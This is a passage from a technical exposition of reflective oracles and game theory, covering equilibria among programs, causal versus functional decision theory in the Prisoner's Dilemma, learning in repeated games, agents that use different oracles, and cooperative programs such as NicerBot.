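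The same freedom makes it important that each player's model contains the other player's actual program. In Matching Pennies, suppose the first player's comparison machine runs a copy of the second player that differs only by a useless instruction. Both the copy and the original respond to the first player's actual program. The first player and the copy are then in equilibrium, so each shows heads half the time. The original second player faces an opponent that shows heads half the time, so its query is a boundary query. The oracle may break this tie differently than it did for the copy, and lead the original to show heads every time. The first player then wins only half its games, although it would win all of them by always showing heads. Every oracle answer is correct, and both programs maximise expected utility according to their models, but the result is not an equilibrium of the actual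 game. The theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues does not cover this case, because it requires each machine to contain the programs that actually play.

### Players that run the same program

Two players in a symmetric game can have the same comparison machine and so make the same query. They must then use the same mixed strategy, although their separate calls to the oracle can still produce different actions. In Stag Hunt this rules out none of the three equilibria, because both players use the same strategy in each.

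It excludes the best equilibria in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with these payoffs.

| First driver, second driver | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Swerve, swerve | 0, 0 |
| Swerve, straight | −1, 1 |
| Straight, swerve | 1, −1 |
| Straight, straight | −10, −10 |

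In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, each swerves with probability 0.9. The first two are Pareto-efficient. The third is not, because each driver's expected payoff is −0.1, and each would get 0 if both swerved for certain.

Adding 10 to each payoff and dividing by 11 rescales the payoffs to between 0 and 1. If swerving is action 1 and both drivers swerve with probability x, their shared comparison machine outputs 1 with probability (10 − 5x)/11. If x = 0, this probability is 10/11, so the oracle would have to answer 1 and the drivers would swerve. If x = 1, it is 5/11, so the oracle would have to answer 0 and they would not swerve. The only consistent value is x = 0.9, where the probability is exactly 1/2. Chicken between identical programs therefore has a single solution, like the liar machine, while Stag Hunt has three, like Echo. No reflective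 oracle gives the identical drivers in Chicken an efficient outcome.

The restriction disappears if the programmer gives each driver's program a different serial number. The drivers then make different queries, so the oracle can tell one to swerve and the other to go straight, or still answer both with probability 0.9. Tewolde and colleagues mention self-driving cars with the same software as a practical case of agents forced to play symmetrically. They also warn that if each driver looks for an asymmetric equilibrium separately, each may pick the one that suits it best, and the two then crash. Drivers that share a reflective oracle cannot make this mistake, because the answer to each driver's query must be a best response to the other's strategy.

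Running the same program restricts how the oracle treats players, but not how it treats actions. In another of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, two players each name a colour and are paid only if they name the same one. Yellow, blue and green pay 12 each, and red pays 10. Nothing distinguishes the three better colours, so players who cannot communicate do best to name red, because choosing at random among the other three would earn them only 4 on average. But the colours are different actions in the players' code, so some reflective oracles lead both players to name yellow, even if they run the same program. The oracle's arbitrary choice helps here by giving the players a convention that the game does not supply.

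### Turning queries into a game

Fallenstein and colleagues also show the reverse construction, which turns any suitable finite set of queries into a game whose equilibria give correct answers to them. The set must be closed, meaning that the machines it mentions make only queries in the set, and there must be a limit B on how many queries each machine makes. For n queries, the game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions.

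A natural first design, with one player for each query (M, p), fails when a machine queries the oracle about itself or repeats a query. The player's probability of playing action 1 represents the probability that the oracle answers 1. Action 0 has payoff p, and the payoff of action 1 is the probability that M outputs 1. These payoffs are meant to make the player prefer action 1 exactly when the oracle should answer 1. But when a machine queries the oracle about itself, the player's move affects its own payoff. For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, action 1 would make the machine output 0, giving a payoff of 0. The player would therefore always choose action 0, with payoff 1/2, even though the only correct answer is a fair coin flip. Repeated queries are a problem because a machine may need independent answers. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, a machine that outputs 1 only after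 two such answers does so with probability x², but a single player's move cannot represent two independent answers.

To solve both problems, Fallenstein and colleagues add B copy players for each main player. The main players' payoffs depend on what the copies do, and each copy provides one independent answer. Each copy also has an auxiliary player that forces it to play action 1 with the same probability as its main player.

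The copy earns 1 if it matches the auxiliary player's action and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player earns 1 if it plays 0 while the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, or if it plays 1 while the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. Let c be the probability that the copy plays 1, and q the probability that the main player does. The auxiliary player expects c(1 − q) from action 0 and (1 − c)q from action 1, so action 0 is better by c − q. If c were greater than q, the auxiliary player would always play 0. The copy would then play 0 to match it, so c would be 0 and could not be greater than q. If c were less than q, both would play 1, so c would be 1 and could not be less than q. So c = q in every equilibrium.

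Echo makes one query, about itself, so its game has three players. The main player earns 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, it earns 1 if its copy plays 1 and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium it plays 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, which are Echo's three consistent values. For the two stag hunters, n and B are both 2. B is 2 because each comparison machine runs the other hunter once for each of its own possible actions. The hunters' queries therefore become a ten-player game.

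Fallenstein and colleagues state this theorem only in the direction from equilibria to oracles, but the same payoffs also give the converse. Given answers that are reflective on the set, let the main players and their copies play action 1 with the corresponding probabilities, and let every auxiliary player choose uniformly at random. The copies and auxiliary players are then indifferent, and each main player is best responding, so this is an equilibrium. For such a finite set of queries, a rule for choosing among equilibria therefore gives a rule for choosing among reflective answers, and vice versa. A computer can also find reflective answers with any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria.

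That search can be slow. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the complexity class PPAD, so it is as hard as finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the same is true of finding an equilibrium that respects a given set of symmetries, so requiring identical players to act alike makes the search no harder in the worst case.

A whole reflective oracle must answer infinitely many queries, including those from programs that run a binary search without a fixed limit, so the reduction to a finite game does not cover it. Equilibria also cannot always be chosen separately for each game. If the payoffs in each of two games depend on the oracle's answers about the players of the other, all the players belong to one closed set, and their strategies must be chosen together.

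## Why these agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Best-response agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma under every reflective oracle because of how each agent's comparison machine evaluates an action.

### Replacing one action and nothing else

We can write a two-player game as a program F that takes both actions and returns an outcome. The actual world runs F(A₁, A₂), where A₁ and A₂ are the outputs of the two players' programs. To evaluate an action a, the first player's comparison machine runs F(a, A₂), which replaces the first player's output with a and runs the second player's program unchanged.

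Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a cellular automaton, a simulated world of cells that update by fixed rules. They evaluate the robot's actions by overwriting the signal that leaves its decision-making component with a 0 or a 1. The new signal can affect later events, but it does not change other robots' decision-making components, even exact copies. This makes the robot a causal agent, because causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause and holds everything else fixed.

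### A gap of one unit

Suppose the second player cooperates with probability y. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the first player expects 3y from cooperating and 4y + (1 − y) = 1 + 3y from defecting. Both expressions use the same y because the second player's program is the same whichever action the first player considers, so defecting is better by exactly 1 for every y.

After dividing the payoffs by 4, and with cooperation as action 1, the comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

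(3y/4 − (1 + 3y)/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8.

The machine runs the second player separately for each action, so a single run may compare cooperating with a cooperator to defecting against a defector. Overall, it still outputs 1 with probability 3/8 under every oracle. Since 3/8 is below 1/2, every reflective oracle must return 0, and the first player defects. The second player defects for the same reason.

In Stag Hunt, the corresponding probability depends on y and can fall on either side of 1/2, so different oracles can lead to different equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is always 3/8, so although there are still as many reflective oracles as real numbers, they all give the same answers to the two players' queries.

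The first player also defects against an opponent that is not a best-response agent, such as a program that queries the oracle about whether the first player is likely to cooperate, then cooperates if so and defects otherwise. The gap is still 1, because the query is about the first player's actual program, not the action that the comparison machine substitutes. The opponent copies the defection, and each player gets 1. Some programs that are not best-response agents can do better against this opponent. The later agents of Wyeth and colleagues also play best responses, so they too defect in a one-round game.

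The result depends on defection being strictly better in every case. If a lone defector gets 3 instead of 4, the gap is 1 − y, which vanishes when the opponent is certain to cooperate. Joint cooperation then makes both players' queries boundary queries, so some reflective oracles lead to it. Any bonus for defecting against a cooperator removes this possibility. If a lone defector gets 4 but a lone cooperator gets 1, the gap is y, so one player may cooperate with any probability if the other is certain to defect, but they cannot both cooperate. Both games therefore have equilibria other than mutual defection, contrary to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which calls games with such ties weak dilemmas and says that mutual defection is still their only equilibrium.

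### Two copies of one program

If both players run the same program, they make the same query and cooperate with the same probability. The gap is still 1, so both defect. Two features of the set-up prevent them from taking advantage of being copies.

One reason these agents defect is that separate oracle calls are independent, even for the same query, so copies that use a reflective oracle share only the probability of each move. If the oracle answered their shared query by flipping a fair coin for each call, they would make the same move only half the time, and neither could infer the other's move from its own. In *Can you control the past?*, by contrast, Carlsmith (2021) describes a deterministic AI system playing against a perfect copy of itself a large distance away, so the two must make the same move.

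The other feature is the causal counterfactual, which would ignore a correlation between the copies' actions even if there were one. If an oracle always gave the same answer to the same query, the copies would always act alike, but the comparison machine would still change one player's action and run the other's program unchanged. It would still output 1 with probability 3/8, and both copies would defect. The independence of oracle calls matters only to an agent that treats its own action as evidence about its copy's.

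One can also change the counterfactual and keep the oracle calls independent. Suppose the comparison machine runs F(a, a), which replaces the action in both places where the shared program occurs. Cooperation then yields 3 and defection yields 1, so the machine outputs 1 with probability (3/4 − 1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/4. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1, and the copies cooperate.

Fallenstein and colleagues require an agent's model of its actions to match the real world for the action it actually takes. The model F(a, a) meets this requirement here because both copies cooperate, so the requirement alone does not make an agent causal.

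### Actions that ratify themselves

A causal agent can take account of what its own action reveals about its opponent and still defect. An action is self-ratifying if it is causally best given what the agent believes once it learns that it will take that action. In 1998 the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard used this idea to justify mixed equilibria, and Fallenstein and colleagues compare their own approach to it.

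In Matching Pennies between players who predict each other well, neither heads nor tails is self-ratifying. If the player who wants a match learns that it will show heads, it should expect the opponent to have foreseen this and to show tails, so it would then prefer tails. The same reasoning applies if it learns that it will show tails. Flipping the coin is self-ratifying because the opponent can foresee the flip but not its result.

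In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that learns it will cooperate should expect its copy to cooperate too. But the player would then get 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, so cooperation is not self-ratifying. If the player learns it will defect, it should expect its copy to defect too, and defecting then yields 1 instead of 0, which makes defection the only self-ratifying choice.

In Stag Hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare are both self-ratifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the choice among several self-ratifying options as an open problem. This is the equilibrium selection problem for a single agent.

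*Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (Gibbard 1992) discusses a further puzzle about mixed equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player finds heads, tails and every mixture of the two equally good, so its preferences cannot explain why it should use a probability of exactly 1/2. Gibbard suggests that the probabilities may describe what each player believes about the other, and that neither player needs to randomise. Reflective oracles offer another explanation, in which the players do randomise but do not choose the probability. Each makes a boundary query, and 1/2 is the only answer probability that is consistent for both.

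### Whether defecting against a copy is a mistake

In a 2014 comment on an earlier version of these agents, Fallenstein noted that they would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but added that this was not meant as an argument for defection. The 2015 paper also adopts CDT without defending it. Philosophers disagree about whether defection is right when the other player is a copy.

Causal theorists argue that the two players are isolated, so neither can affect what the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cooperating with a psychological twin as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good news about what the twin will do but does not cause it. Whatever the twin does, the player gets more by defecting.

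Hofstadter (1983) argued in a *Scientific American* column that ideal reasoners would cooperate instead. If reasoning alone determines the right move, then all ideal reasoners in the same position must reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren working separately both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and rely on the others to do the same.

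This argument requires only that the players share a strategy, not that their moves be correlated. Suppose two copies each cooperate independently with probability x. In this game, each expects a payoff of 1 + 2x, which is highest when x = 1.

In some games the best shared strategy is random. Hofstadter imagines a game in which twenty people can each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars only if no one else sends one. Superrational players would each send a telegram with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that someone wins. Twenty copies of a best-response agent would all send telegrams, and none would win. Sending is strictly better for each copy if there is any chance that all the others refrain, so the only consistent probability of sending is 1. An agent that chooses for all its copies must therefore compare randomized strategies as well as definite actions.

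Hofstadter tested the argument on twenty friends, each of whom chose one move to play against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each, while a defector matched with a cooperator got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had reasons unrelated to superrationality. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector.

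This result shows that the argument depends on the players reasoning alike, though it does not refute the argument. Hofstadter accepts that players should defect if they consider their decisions independent of the others'. In this group, a cooperator who had switched to defecting would have earned $39 instead of $15. Two copies of the same program, however, are certain to reason alike.

Gibbard's distinction between two kinds of conditional suggests an objection even in that case. A player may be right to think "if I am going to cooperate, my copy will too". It does not follow that "if I were to cooperate, my copy would too", and Gibbard holds that decisions should depend on the second kind of conditional. In his example, someone has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a test. This person is reliable at arithmetic and so can truthfully say,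 "If I am going to mark $130, then the total is $130." But marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, because the total is $125. On this view, Hofstadter's reasoners must first work out which move is rational, and cannot choose the answer they would like.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) offers a reply. It proposes that an agent should ask which output of its decision function (the rule that turns its beliefs and goals into an action) would have the best outcome. If a twin computes the same function, the agent should imagine both of their actions changing together, as in the model F(a, a). A defender of functional decision theory can point out that the output of a decision function depends on which outcomes the agent prefers, unlike the sum of 58 and 67.

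*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that an FDT agent defects against an opponent that does not share its decision function, such as a CDT agent. The paper also considers opponents whose decision functions are only similar. Suppose the opponent would match either move with probability 0.8. With the payoffs used here, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 for defecting, so an FDT agent cooperates. It cooperates at any matching probability above 2/3.

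Supporters of FDT also argue that its agents earn more. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a dilemma in which two FDT twins earn $1,000,000 each and two CDT twins earn $1,000 each. David Lewis argued in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins is a form of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor fills a box with $1,000,000 only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1,000 behind. Causal theorists answer a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by saying that such problems reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that the predictor rewards a choice and not a way of reasoning, so any agent can get the million by predictably leaving the $1,000.

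According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem and still hold that leaving it is irrational. Similarly, a programmer who writes one program for both players causes both moves, so under CDT the programmer should write a program that cooperates with its copy. The disagreement is about what a program should do once it is playing.

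FDT also has a technical problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes it as a version of CDT that chooses a decision rule instead of an action and uses logical instead of physical causation. Choosing a rule is not enough for cooperation, because the agent's rule does not physically cause its twin's. FDT must therefore specify what else would change if a function had a different output, which the paper notes would require something like a formal theory of logical causation.

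When two players have identical code, one can replace the action in both places, as F(a, a) does. But a search for identical code misses a copy that contains an extra, useless instruction, and no general procedure can determine whether two programs compute the same function. Whether they do may even depend on the oracle, since two versions of Echo that differ only in such an instruction can behave differently under the same oracle. A reflective oracle doesn't supply the missing theory either, because its answers reveal how likely each program is to cooperate, but not how likely one would be to cooperate if the other's output were different.

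## Repeated games and the assumption of a shared oracle

In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, best-response agents defect under every reflective oracle, so there is only one equilibrium. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its later moves depend on the other's earlier ones, and mutual cooperation becomes one equilibrium among many.

### Threats and patience

Suppose the game never ends, and each player values a payoff one round later at δ times its present value. The discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient player. A player with a *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Against this player, always cooperating yields 3 per round. Defecting yields 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is a discounted average of 4(1 − δ) + δ = 4 − 3δ. If δ is at least 1/3, cooperating is at least as good as defecting, so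 two grim trigger players are in equilibrium. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, for any δ.

The agents are still causal, since the comparison machine leaves the opponent's program unchanged. But that program now takes the history of play as input, so defecting today changes what the opponent does tomorrow. With δ = 2/3 and payoffs divided by 4, the machine outputs 1 (for cooperation) with probability 5/8 against a grim trigger opponent and 11/24 against one that always defects. The first probability is above 1/2 and the second is below it, so both patterns of play are self-consistent. By the extension theorem, some reflective oracles lead the players to cooperate forever and others lead them to defect forever.

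Many other patterns are possible. Suppose the second player always cooperates, the first defects every other round, and both defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. In the long run, the first player averages 3.5 per round and the second 1.5. The second player would get only 1 per round under permanent defection, so it keeps cooperating if δ is at least about 0.77.

The *folk theorem*, which game theorists knew in the 1950s before anyone published it, generalises these examples. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by mixing or alternating the outcomes of a single round. A player's security level, which is 1 in this game, is the most it can get per round when the other tries to hold its payoff down. For any feasible pair that gives both players more than their security levels, the repeated game has an equilibrium with average payoffs as close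 to that pair as desired, provided the players are patient enough. Patience matters because the threat works only if future losses outweigh the immediate gain. Below δ = 1/3, no threat can sustain permanent mutual cooperation, since defecting gains 1 at once and the harshest punishment lowers the defector's payoff by only 2 in each later round.

The game must also be open-ended. If the players know which round is last, both defect in it regardless of what happened earlier. Neither can then threaten to punish defection in the round before, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

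### How beliefs decide when a player defects

So far, each player has known the other's program. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who have to learn each other's strategies. In their example, as Wyeth and colleagues present it, each player uses a grim trigger strategy and either plans a date to defect first or plans never to do so. The best response to any belief about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so a player only has to choose its date.

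To find the best date, suppose both players have cooperated so far, and one is deciding whether to defect now or in the next round. Waiting costs 1 in the current round whatever the opponent does, because the player gets 3 instead of 4, or 0 instead of 1. In the next round, waiting gains 3 if the opponent cooperates in both rounds, because the player then gets 4 instead of 1. All other payoffs are the same. Waiting one round is therefore worthwhile if

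3δ × P(the opponent cooperates in both rounds) > 1.

With δ = 2/3, the probability must be above 1/2.

Suppose the player thinks its opponent's date is equally likely to be any of rounds 1 to 10. If both are still cooperating at the start of round 6, five dates remain, and the opponent cooperates in both rounds 6 and 7 for three of them. The probability that it cooperates in the current round and the next is therefore 3/5, so the player waits. In round 7 this probability is 2/4, so the player is indifferent. In round 8 it is 1/3, so the player defects.

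Now suppose instead that the player gives probability w to an opponent that never defects first. It gives half the remaining probability to round 1, a quarter to round 2, and so on. The one-round test is no longer enough, because each round of cooperation makes it more likely that the opponent will never defect first, and a player may accept a poor bet now for the sake of later rounds. Compared with defecting immediately, cooperating for ever changes the player's expected discounted total by

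3w − (3/4)(1 − w).

This is positive if w is above 1/5. Any date in between is worse than at least one of these two plans.

| Belief about the opponent's first defection | Best plan when δ = 2/3 | Play if both players hold this belief |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in each of rounds 1 to 10 | Defect in round 7 or 8 | Six or seven rounds of cooperation, then defection |
| Never with probability 10% | Defect in round 1 | Permanent defection |
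| Never with probability 50% | Never defect first | Permanent cooperation |

The payoffs, the patience and the available strategies are the same in every row, so the outcomes differ only because the players' beliefs do. In each row, both players have a grain of truth, since they give positive probability to what the other actually does. After five rounds of cooperation, each player in the last row is 97% sure that the other will never defect first. The players in the middle row also predict each other correctly from the second round on, but only because they have ended cooperation themselves. If a player from the middle row meets one from the last row, cooperation fails in round 1.

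### What the convergence theorems leave open

Kalai and Lehrer's result concerns approximate equilibria of the whole repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these include both permanent cooperation and permanent defection. Wyeth and colleagues apply the result to Bayesian players whose beliefs cover every strategy computable with a given reflective oracle. If the players know the payoffs and see each other's moves, then with probability 1 their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues also show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had said was necessary.

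Players who don't know the game need a different method. Leike and colleagues show why with two Bayesian players in repeated Matching Pennies. One repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Each starts out nearly certain that departing from its routine would bring a reward of 0 forever. The player who wants a match wins two-thirds of the time and the other wins one-third, so neither does badly enough to risk a change. The player who wins less often could win far more by predicting its opponent, but it never learns this, and play never approaches an equilibrium.

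Thompson sampling avoids this problem by making players explore. A player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing an approximate best response tends to 1. The result holds in any game computable with the oracle, even if the players initially know nothing about the game or each other.

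Neither theorem identifies which equilibrium the players reach. Players who know each other's programs reach a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but learners may not, because they may never learn how an opponent would respond to moves that nobody makes. For example, two players who have settled into permanent defection might both be wrong about what would follow an offer to cooperate, and they would never observe anything that corrected the mistake.

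### How the oracle affects a learning player

The oracle can affect the outcome by breaking ties. Suppose both players in the example have w = 1/5. Each is then indifferent in round 1 between defecting immediately and cooperating for ever, so the oracle's answer to a boundary query determines its choice. If the oracle answers in favour of cooperation with probability r, independently for each player, they cooperate for ever with probability r² and otherwise end up defecting for ever. The tie does not recur, because a first round of mutual cooperation raises w to 1/3.

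This source of randomness is also essential to the convergence result. John Nachbar proved that, in many repeated games, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties: players using its strategies learn to predict each other, it contains simple modifications of its members, it contains approximate best responses, and for each random strategy it also contains a deterministic one that only makes moves the random one might make. Wyeth and colleagues point out that their class lacks the last property. It contains a random strategy that, in round t, asks the oracle about the t-th program on a numbered list and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, and in the round matching its number, it makes a move that the random strategy never makes.

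The oracle also shapes a player's beliefs before any tie arises, by completing programs that never halt. Suppose a player's prior puts 10% on an opponent that never defects first, 15% on the program Loop, and 75% on defection dates spread as before, with half of that on round 1, a quarter on round 2, and so on. Loop produces no output, so the oracle can complete it as any strategy. If the oracle completes it as one that never defects first, the player assigns a total of 25% to such an opponent and cooperates for ever. If the oracle completes it as one that always defects, the player does best to defect in round 1. The oracle can therefore determine whether two players with this prior cooperate or defect permanently, and in both cases they strictly prefer the action they choose.

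Completion is also central to Wyeth and colleagues' reply to Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). That paper describes a feedback loop in which a player acts on its prediction, the opponent changes its behaviour in response, and the prediction becomes wrong. In Matching Pennies, players escape this loop only by randomising, which requires each player's two actions to have exactly equal expected payoffs. A small random change to the payoffs would almost certainly break this tie.

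A simplified calculation shows how completion can restore the tie. Suppose a player cares only about the current round and gives 10% probability to Loop. Its other hypotheses together predict heads with probability 0.52. If the oracle completes Loop with a 0.32 probability of heads, the overall prediction is 0.9 × 0.52 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.5, an exact tie. If a change in the payoffs moves the point of indifference to 0.49, a completion of 0.22 restores the tie. The actual problem is harder because the player's other hypotheses also depend on the oracle, and the fixed-point theorem must make all these probabilities consistent at once. For very impatient players, the convergence theorem requires such ties in nearly all later rounds, since a player with a strict preference does not randomise.

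This reply limits the scope of the impossibility result but does not refute it. With any given oracle, programs can compute only countably many payoffs. If someone fixes the oracle first and then draws a payoff from a continuous distribution, the players will almost certainly be unable to compute it, and the convergence theorem will not apply. But within the countable class, the oracle makes possible the coincidences that Foster and Young considered too unlikely, provided both players use the oracle that makes their beliefs consistent with each other.

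### Two players with different oracles

The equilibrium results assume that all players use the same oracle. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, however, the two hunters could use different reflective oracles. One hunter could have an oracle that would lead both to hunt stag if they shared it, and the other could have an oracle that would lead both to hunt hare.

The first hunter's comparison machine runs the partner's program with the first oracle, where the partner hunts stag. The comparison therefore favours stag, and the first hunter expects a payoff of 4. The second hunter's machine runs the first hunter's program with the second oracle, which leads the second hunter to choose hare. The first hunter hunts stag alone and gets 0, while the second catches a hare and gets 3.

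Both oracles answered every query correctly, and both hunters maximised expected utility according to their models. But a reflective oracle is correct only about programs that use that oracle, and the partner's program was using a different one. The first hunter cannot discover the mistake by querying its oracle further, because the oracle's answers describe what the partner would do with the same oracle. In Chicken the result can be worse, because the drivers crash if each driver's oracle selects the equilibrium in which that driver goes straight.

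In some games, players can use different reflective oracles without harm. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and in Matching Pennies, all reflective oracles lead to the same strategies. In other two-player zero-sum games, different oracles may lead to different strategies, but these still form an equilibrium, because any combination of equilibrium strategies in such a game is an equilibrium. Miscoordination requires several equilibria whose strategies can't always be combined into another equilibrium, which is also why equilibrium selection matters.

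Learning can sometimes fix this problem. A partner that always hunts hare follows a computable strategy, and every reflective oracle's class of strategies includes it. A player who learns from repeated hunts will therefore learn to predict the partner, whichever oracle the player uses, and will switch to hare. The player then avoids hunting stag alone, but the pair settles on the worse equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues similarly expect their convergence results to hold in an environment that uses no oracle, provided that its behaviour is computable with the player's oracle. A partner that uses a different oracle may not meet this condition, because oracles differ in which strategies they make computable. The player's beliefs may then contain no grain of truth, in which case the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

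In their conclusion, Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify. They otherwise find a reflective model of human reasoning at least distantly plausible. People should assume that others have roughly the same computing power as themselves, and limited minds must eventually stop reasoning about each other's reasoning. Reflective oracles are one model of how that reasoning stops, but two people could stop in different places.

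The assumption of a shared oracle is most natural for an agent that predicts itself. Wyeth and colleagues consider one such agent, Self-AIXI, which predicts its future moves from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them, and chooses the current action that looks best given those predictions. It can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment, since it does not have to agree on an oracle with other agents.

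More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share an oracle. The second case is fairly easy to imagine, because a designer could give every part of one system the same oracle. In a culture, the shared oracle would have to represent expectations that people already have in common, such as a custom of hunting stag. The origin of the custom would then explain their success. Customs also cover only familiar situations, whereas a reflective oracle selects an equilibrium for every game that programs can play, including those nobody has encountered.

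Players who each compute a reflective oracle, instead of being given one, can be sure of converging to the same oracle only if they agree beforehand on the details of the search. The algorithm of Leike and colleagues searches through partial lists of answers and backtracks when a list proves inconsistent. It needs a numbering of all possible queries and a rule for which consistent extension to try first, and the proof that it converges to a reflective oracle works with any choice of either. Players who made these choices differently could therefore converge to different oracles. Even players who made the same choices could have different answers if they stopped at different times, because they could not tell whether their current answers were final.

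## Programs that match the opponent's cooperation

Best-response agents defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma under every reflective oracle, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Other programs can cooperate, and the simplest of these cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. When two such programs play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent, and the oracle determines which occurs. With a small change to the program, the outcome no longer depends on the choice of oracle.

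### Matching by queries

Suppose each player's program receives the other's source code and can query the oracle about the probability y that the other cooperates against it. To cooperate with probability y, the program could draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and cooperate if u is below y. It needs only enough binary digits of u and y to tell which is larger.

The program therefore queries the oracle at 1/2 to find which half of the interval contains y, and flips a fair coin to determine which half contains u. It cooperates if u is in the lower half and y is in the upper half, and defects if the reverse is true. If both numbers are in the same half, the program repeats the procedure within that half. Each round ends the procedure with probability 1/2, so the program makes two queries on average. The procedure still works when y lies on a boundary. If y is exactly 1/2, for example, the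 first answer may indicate either half, but every later answer indicates the half closer to 1/2.

With the payoffs used so far, a player that cooperates with probability x against an opponent that cooperates with probability y expects

1 − x + 3y.

Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Let x and y be the probabilities that the two programs cooperate. If both programs match, the only condition is x = y, so every common probability from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and each player's payoff is 1 + 2x. The two programs query the oracle only about each other, so they form a closed set. By the extension theorem, there is a reflective oracle for every value of x.

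The oracle can therefore produce anything from mutual defection, worth 1 to each player, to mutual cooperation, worth 3. Scott Garrabrant's post *cooperative oracles introduction* (2017) uses this pair of programs to motivate choosing an oracle that favours cooperation. If the oracle is arbitrary, the programs themselves must exclude the bad fixed points.

### Armstrong's programs

Stuart Armstrong looked for programs that could use a reflective oracle to reach outcomes other than Nash equilibria. His first program, LP (for "locally Pareto"), uses the oracle to estimate both players' strategies, then checks whether a small shift in both would benefit both players. If not, it plays its predicted strategy. If so, it moves a small part of its probability towards the better action, which would make the oracle's prediction wrong. A reflective oracle can therefore only predict strategies from which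 no such shift would benefit both players.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players raise their probability of cooperating by h, each gains 2h. They can both do this until one of them cooperates with certainty, so every fixed point is Pareto-efficient, up to the precision of the estimates. But LP's choice assumes that its opponent will shift too, which may be false. Against an unconditional defector, LP ends up cooperating and gets 0.

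Armstrong's second version defects if its expected payoff is below 1, the amount it can secure by defecting. When two copies of this version meet, at least one cooperates with certainty, and the other cooperates with some probability between 1/3 and 1. If that probability is 1, both get 3. If it is 1/3, the player who cooperates with certainty gets 1 and the other gets 11/3. The oracle can no longer produce an inefficient outcome, but it still determines how the players divide the gains.

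In Stag Hunt, small improvements are not enough to move players from joint hare to joint stag. If both players hunt stag with probability s, each expects 4s² − 3s + 3, which falls as s rises from 0 to 3/8 and then increases. Two LP programs can therefore remain at joint hare. Armstrong considered a program that raises its probability of hunting stag even where this lowers its payoff. Two copies of this program reach joint stag, but to get an LP partner to hunt stag too, it must first hunt stag with probability 3/4. Against a partner that always hunts hare, it then gets an average of 3/4 instead of 3.

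### NicerBot

In a comment on Armstrong's proposal, Jessica Taylor gave a much simpler program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, called NicerBot. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise matches its opponent. When two copies play, their probabilities of cooperating must satisfy

x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x.

Subtracting both sides of each equation from 1 gives the probabilities of defecting:

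1 − x = (1 − ε)(1 − y) and 1 − y = (1 − ε)(1 − x).

If either program defected with positive probability, each would have to defect less often than the other, which is impossible. Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1 − x = (1 − ε)²(1 − x), so x = 1 and y = 1. Every reflective oracle must therefore predict mutual cooperation, however small the positive ε is. The same holds if only one player has a positive ε and the other matches exactly.

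NicerBot can also be seen as a version of Armstrong's second program that accepts only outcomes in which it cooperates no more often than its opponent. If both programs impose this condition, they must cooperate equally often, and the only efficient outcome is that both cooperate with certainty.

| Opponent | Probability that NicerBot cooperates | NicerBot's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
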